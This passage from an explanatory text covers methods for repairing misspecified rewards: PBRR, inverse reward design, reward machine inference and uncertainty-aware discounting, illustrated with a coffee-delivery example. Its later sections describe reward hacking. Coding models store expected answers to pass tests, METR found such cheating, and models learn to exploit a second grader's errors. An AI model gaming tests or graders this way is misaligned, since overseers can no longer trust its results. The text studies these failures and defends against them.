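4. Fit *g* again to all the answers so far.

The reference policy provides deliveries to contrast with the trained agent's. The agent nearly always takes the direct route, so comparing two of its own deliveries would rarely reveal that Tom minds about the carpet. If his staff carry coffee by a clean route, comparing the agent's deliveries with theirs reveals his objection at once.

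### Lowering the reward of the rejected route

PBRR fits the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the return of τ₁ minus the return of τ₂. Under U, the clean route has a return of 0.729 and the direct route has a return of 0, so the model predicts Tom will choose the clean route about 67% of the time. If all the rewards were ten times as large, it would predict 99.9%. The scale of the rewards therefore represents how reliably a person picks the better trajectory.

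The correction minimises a loss with three terms, L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻. Here *g*(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along a trajectory:

- L_pref is the usual preference loss. It is large when the corrected reward gives a low probability to the answers people gave.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the person. It is the average of *g*(τ₁)² + *g*(τ₂)², so it discourages changes where the proxy seems to be right.
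- L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. It is the average of *g*(τ)² for the preferred trajectory only.

Under R, the direct route returns 0.9 and the clean route 0.729. Suppose Tom's answers imply that the clean route should return 0.729 more than the direct one, as it does under U. The difference between the two returns then has to change by 0.9. L_pref is the same whether the clean route gains 0.9 or the direct route loses 0.9, but the gain would raise L⁻ to 0.81, while the loss would leave it at zero. PBRR therefore tends to subtract 1 from the reward for the final step through the doorway. After discounting, this lowers the direct route's return by 0.9 to zero, and both clean routes become optimal.

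Raising the reward of the preferred trajectory can limit an agent's exploration. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this in a task where a robot must water tomatoes. Their reference policy watered only a few of the plants, but people usually preferred its trajectories to the agent's, so its steps received high rewards when L_pref was used alone. The agent learned to copy those steps and did not explore the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

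Lowering rewards works best when the proxy never gives less reward than the true objective does. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this describes most known examples of reward hacking. PBRR doesn't require this condition, because the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, which makes it easier for later corrections to raise a reward.

PBRR can sometimes correct the proxy reward with a single comparison. Suppose the proxy ranks the best of 100 options second, behind one that it overrates. PBRR immediately compares the overrated option with the reference policy's choice and lowers the overrated option's reward. A method that compared random pairs would need 50 comparisons on average to include the overrated option.

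PBRR can also stop too early, as in this choice between four drinks, where the reference policy always chooses water:

| Drink | Proxy | True objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | 4 | 1 |
| Tea | 3 | 3 |
| Water | 2 | 2 |
| Juice | 1 | 4 |

The agent first chooses coffee. The person prefers water to coffee, so PBRR lowers the reward for coffee, and the agent switches to tea. The person prefers tea to water, and the proxy already ranks tea higher, so PBRR makes no further changes. The agent never tries juice, the best drink. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a case with the same structure.

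### What PBRR guarantees about the objective

One of their theorems bounds the cumulative regret, the total amount by which the compared policies fall short of the best policy under U. It assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights and features, and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the regret after *T* rounds is at most proportional to √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round.

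This result requires a version of PBRR that can stop using the reference policy. A reference policy that is worse than the best one would otherwise add the same loss in every round, so the total loss would grow in proportion to *T*. This version uses the reference policy only while it might still be optimal and the comparison is informative enough. At other times, it compares the two possibly optimal policies whose difference is most uncertain given the data. Finding those policies is intractable in the benchmark tasks, so the experiments always use the reference policy and the theorem does not cover them.

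Another theorem applies to the simpler version. It assumes that people make no mistakes, that they judge a trajectory by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, and that they compare every trajectory the agent could produce with every trajectory the reference policy could produce. It also assumes that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. Under these assumptions, if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under U.

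The agent's policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so none of its trajectories ranks below the reference policy's under that reward. People have already compared these trajectories, and the corrected reward matches their answers, so the agent's trajectories are no worse under U either. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. The experiments also don't fully meet the proof's conditions, because they use noisy answers based on returns.

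PBRR and JIRP both revise a model after a disagreement, but the disagreement is about different things:

| | JIRP | PBRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is compared | H's predictions and the observed rewards | the reward's ranking of two trajectories and a person's ranking |
| What counts as disagreement | a different reward at any step | the person prefers the trajectory with the lower return |
| What changes | the hypothesis H | the reward used for training |
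| Guarantee about R | in the limit, H matches R on every attainable label sequence, if episodes are long enough | none, because the designer supplies the proxy |
| Guarantee about U | none | under strict assumptions, a policy that stops changing is at least as good as the reference policy |

JIRP could help where nobody has written down the actual reward, as with the faulty cup sensor. The agent would first infer H from its observed rewards, and people's comparisons could then correct H.

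### The benchmarks and the number of comparisons

The experiments use four tasks in which an earlier study had found reward hacking:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic rules | ignores the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of treatment first | sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
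| Motorway traffic | rewards a high average speed | self-driving cars block the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | pays for tomatoes that only look watered | stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with methods that learn a reward from scratch, methods that correct the proxy in other ways, and one that optimises the proxy while staying close to the reference policy. They scaled the results so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained directly on the true objective scores 1. PBRR outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds (722 comparisons on the tomato task and 12,482 on the pandemic task), it scored substantially higher than every other method on three tasks and matched a method that learns the reward from scratch on the traffic task.

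Each of the main methods was later run nine times. On every task except traffic, PBRR did significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. No competitor did significantly better than PBRR on any task once the comparisons had begun.

The tomato task shows why learning a reward function from scratch is difficult. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better trajectory had more visits to tomatoes, so the learned function rewarded every visit, although only the first visit to each plant waters it. The resulting agent stayed with a single tomato. Another method corrected the proxy reward but compared only the agent's own trajectories. These all led towards the sprinkler, so the method raised the rewards for the tomatoes on the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

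PBRR did about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, but with a random proxy reward it did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task, so the proxy has to contain some useful information. In the insulin task, training the agent on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient's outcomes worse.

A program that knew the true objective gave all the answers in these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so many from human experts would cost too much. If a person needed a minute for each comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take 104 hours. They also tested noisier answers on the tomato task. Raising the noise setting by 10% did not affect performance, but doubling it reduced performance. For a pair that the program had judged correctly 90% of the time, doubling the setting lowered its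 accuracy to 75%.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also learn something about U without asking further questions, by considering the environment for which the designer wrote the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to what they consider good behaviour in the environment they had in mind.

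Suppose a designer can write one of two rewards for coffee delivery, one that ignores carpets and one that penalises ruining them. An observer initially thinks the designer is equally likely to care about carpets or not. The observer also assumes that the probability of writing a reward is proportional to e^(β × true return), where the true return is what the resulting policy earns in the training environment under the true reward U. A larger β means the designer more reliably chooses the reward with the higher true return. The designer writes the reward that ignores carpets.

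| Training floor | Probability of this reward if the designer doesn't care | If the designer cares | Updated probability that the designer cares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carpet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Carpet in the doorway, β = 1 | 54% | 33% | 37% |
| Carpet in the doorway, β = 10 | 85% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

On a floor without a carpet, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the designer's choice gives no evidence about carpets. An agent that later enters an office with a carpet in the doorway should therefore remain unsure which reward the designer intended. The direct route has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, while a four-step route that avoids the carpet returns 0.729 under either reward. If the only carpet-free route took nine steps, it would return 0.43, and an agent that maximised expected return would choose the direct route. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes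 a more cautious agent that avoids states whose reward varies widely between the plausible objectives, so it might still take the nine-step route. The paper's abstract says its experiments suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

But the method would fail in Tom's office. Tom wrote his reward for a floor that already had a carpet in the doorway, and he forgot about it. An observer who assumes β = 10 would be almost certain that he doesn't care about the carpet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design relies on the written reward working nearly optimally in the environment it was written for, and that the proxy rewards in their benchmark don't meet this condition.

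*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments and combines them into one estimate. This can help if the designer notices the carpet on at least one floor. With β = 10, a single reward that penalises carpet damage in the doorway raises the probability that the designer cares about it from 50% to 87%.

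Combining the rewards this way assumes that, given the true objective, the designer writes each one independently. A repeated oversight violates this assumption. If Tom forgets the carpet on three identical floors, the observer with β = 1 lowers the probability that he cares about the carpet from 50% to 18%, even though all three rewards contain the same mistake.

The observer must also include carpets among the possible concerns. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible objectives can differ from the set of rewards the designer could write. It can therefore include concerns that the designer had no way to express, but only if someone thinks of them.

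### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If Tom's staff always avoid the doorway, their behaviour is evidence about what people in the office want. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from behaviour, without seeing any rewards. Their observer knows how likely the demonstrator is to take each action in each place after each sequence of labels. They assume the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

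If a person on the same cell acts differently after two label sequences, those sequences must have led to different states of the machine. For example, someone who walks towards the coffee machine before the pickup and towards the office afterwards must be in a different state each time. The method uses a SAT solver to look for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs, then calculates rewards that explain the behaviour.

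Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour doesn't determine the rewards. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in the given environment, and prove that their method recovers the true machine up to this equivalence. With γ = 0.9, these two ways of paying for coffee are policy-equivalent:

| Event | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
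| First coffee pickup | 0 | 0.45 |
| Any later step before delivery | 0 | −0.05 |
| Delivery | 1 | 0.5 |

Under either machine, the direct route returns 0.9 and the four-step routes return 0.729. A JIRP agent could distinguish the machines at the first pickup because it sees the rewards, but someone who only watches the behaviour cannot. This ambiguity is harmless, but ambiguity is more serious when the environment never presents the relevant choice. For example, an observer can't tell whether people care about carpets by watching them in a building without any.

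In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels. They infer from behaviour both the machine's transitions and which places should count as the same event. Their method requires behaviour only for histories of up to |S|*u*² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and *u* is an upper limit on the number of machine states. On the six-cell floor with a two-state machine, that is 24 steps. The result is again unique only up to policy-equivalence.

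A person acts on U, but a trained agent acts on the reward it received, so an observer who watched the trained agent in Tom's office would at best recover R, including the mistake.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Every inference from choices also needs an assumption about how people choose. Suppose a person walks past one cup of coffee to collect a full jug ten steps later. If the person discounts with γ = 0.99, the jug must be worth at least 1/0.99¹⁰ = 1.11 cups. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude it is worth at least 1/0.9¹⁰ = 2.87 cups. An agent trained on that value may go much further for a jug than the person would want. Skalse and Abate have shown in general how such errors affect the inferred reward.

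The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose Tom compares two short clips. In one, the agent carries coffee towards the office but hasn't arrived, and in the other it bumps into a wall. Neither clip contains a reward, so a model based on total reward predicts that Tom has no preference, but he would surely choose the first. A learner that uses this model may treat walking towards the office as valuable in itself. Earlier research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's choices between clips depend more on how far the actions fall short of optimal ones than on the total reward. Partly for this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues usually compare whole episodes.

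Sometimes no reward the learner can represent explains the person's choices. Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 for robots that learn from people. In their approach, the robot estimates both which reward best explains the choices and how well it explains them. If even the best reward explains them poorly, that is evidence that the robot's set of possible rewards is incomplete.

Suppose a learner assumes that Tom cares only about delivery time and shows him 20 pairs of routes. In half of them, the faster route is clean and the slower one ruins the carpet. The reverse is true in the other half. Tom always chooses the clean route, so he picks the faster one half the time. The learner's best estimate is that delivery time has no effect on Tom's choices, so they look random to the learner.

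A poor fit could also mean that Tom answers at random. The learner can check by repeating some questions. Someone answering at random would often change their answers, but Tom gives the same ones again, so the learner is missing something he cares about. The learner can't tell what that is from the repeated answers, so someone may still have to suggest the carpet.

### Held-out tests and second graders

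When language models are trained to write software, the reward often depends on whether the code passes certain tests. Developers can check this reward against other tests not used in training. A program that stores the expected answers will pass the known tests and probably fail the new ones. If such a program has an independent 50% chance of passing each new test, it will fail at least one of five about 97% of the time. But if both sets of tests are based on the same misunderstanding of the task, adding more tests based on it won't reveal the problem.

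A second grader, either a person or a model, can also read the code or the record of how the agent produced it. METR found the cheating behind the passed tests this way. The grader's usefulness depends on how often cheating occurs as well as on how much of it the grader catches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 successful runs involve cheating, and the grader flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest runs. It then flags 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so only 27% of the flags are correct, and somebody has to check them.

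If developers train the model on the second grader's verdicts, those verdicts become part of R, and the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. A high score from that grader is then no longer independent evidence about the objective.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

People who evaluate the same behaviour may disagree, and an agent can treat their disagreement as a warning. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that an agent choose actions by the score

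*J*(*s*, *a*) = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)).

Here μ is the average of several separately learned Q-values for the action, σₘ measures how much they differ, and σₕ measures how much people's ratings of the reward differ. The numbers λ, α and β set the strength of the discount, so β means something different here than in inverse reward design.

With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, suppose the Q-value estimates are all 0.9 for the direct route and all 0.729 for the clean route. If people's ratings of the direct route have a standard deviation of 0.2, its score falls to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the agent takes the clean route. If everyone overlooks the carpet, the standard deviation is zero, so the score stays at 0.9 and the agent takes the direct route.

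Singha tested the method on grids with traps that gave a high observed reward but were bad under the true objective. In the last 100 training episodes on the largest grid, an agent using the method visited traps 274 times, 93.6% less than a standard deep Q-learning agent, which visited them about 4,290 times. Another comparison on a grid of the same size gives 10 visits against 141, a similar percentage reduction but with much lower counts, so the reduction is clearer than the absolute numbers.

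On the smallest grid, the standard agent made 16.2 visits and the full method made practically none. Using only the disagreement between Q-values left 4 visits, and using only that between ratings left 9. Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return fell from 77.6 to 3.2, but the returns given for the new method, 9.1 observed and −4.0 true, differ by 13.1. The true return improved from −19.8 but was still negative.

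The ratings came from three simulated annotators, one of whom gave highly variable rewards specifically to the traps. The experiment therefore assumed that people disagree most where the reward is wrong. Singha acknowledges this assumption, but the results don't show that it holds for real annotators. Disagreement between Q-values can't substitute for annotator disagreement for long, because if R consistently rewards a ruined carpet, more training will bring all the Q-values closer to the same wrong value.

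### What people see and what they miss

In the tomato task, people can be misled even when they know exactly what they want, because the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The simulated judge in the PBRR experiments avoided this error because it calculated its answers from the true objective. A person watching through the robot's camera might prefer the trajectory that ends at the sprinkler. The proxy also ranks that trajectory higher, so PBRR would then treat the proxy's ranking as correct, and L⁺ would discourage the correction that the reward needs.

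A similar problem could arise in Tom's office if he judged deliveries from a floor plan that showed only the agent's position. He would see a quick delivery and a slow one, but not the stain, and would probably choose the quick one. He could judge better if he visited the office or saw a photograph of the carpet after each delivery, but someone would have to know to photograph the carpet.

People can also judge only the trajectories they are shown. In PBRR, these come from the current agent and the reference policy, so a fault that neither has reached remains untested. In the insulin task, the repaired reward worked for the amount of training used during the repair, but longer training exposed problems that the earlier comparisons had not corrected. Anyone who keeps training an agent on a repaired reward therefore needs to check its new behaviour and ask for further comparisons.
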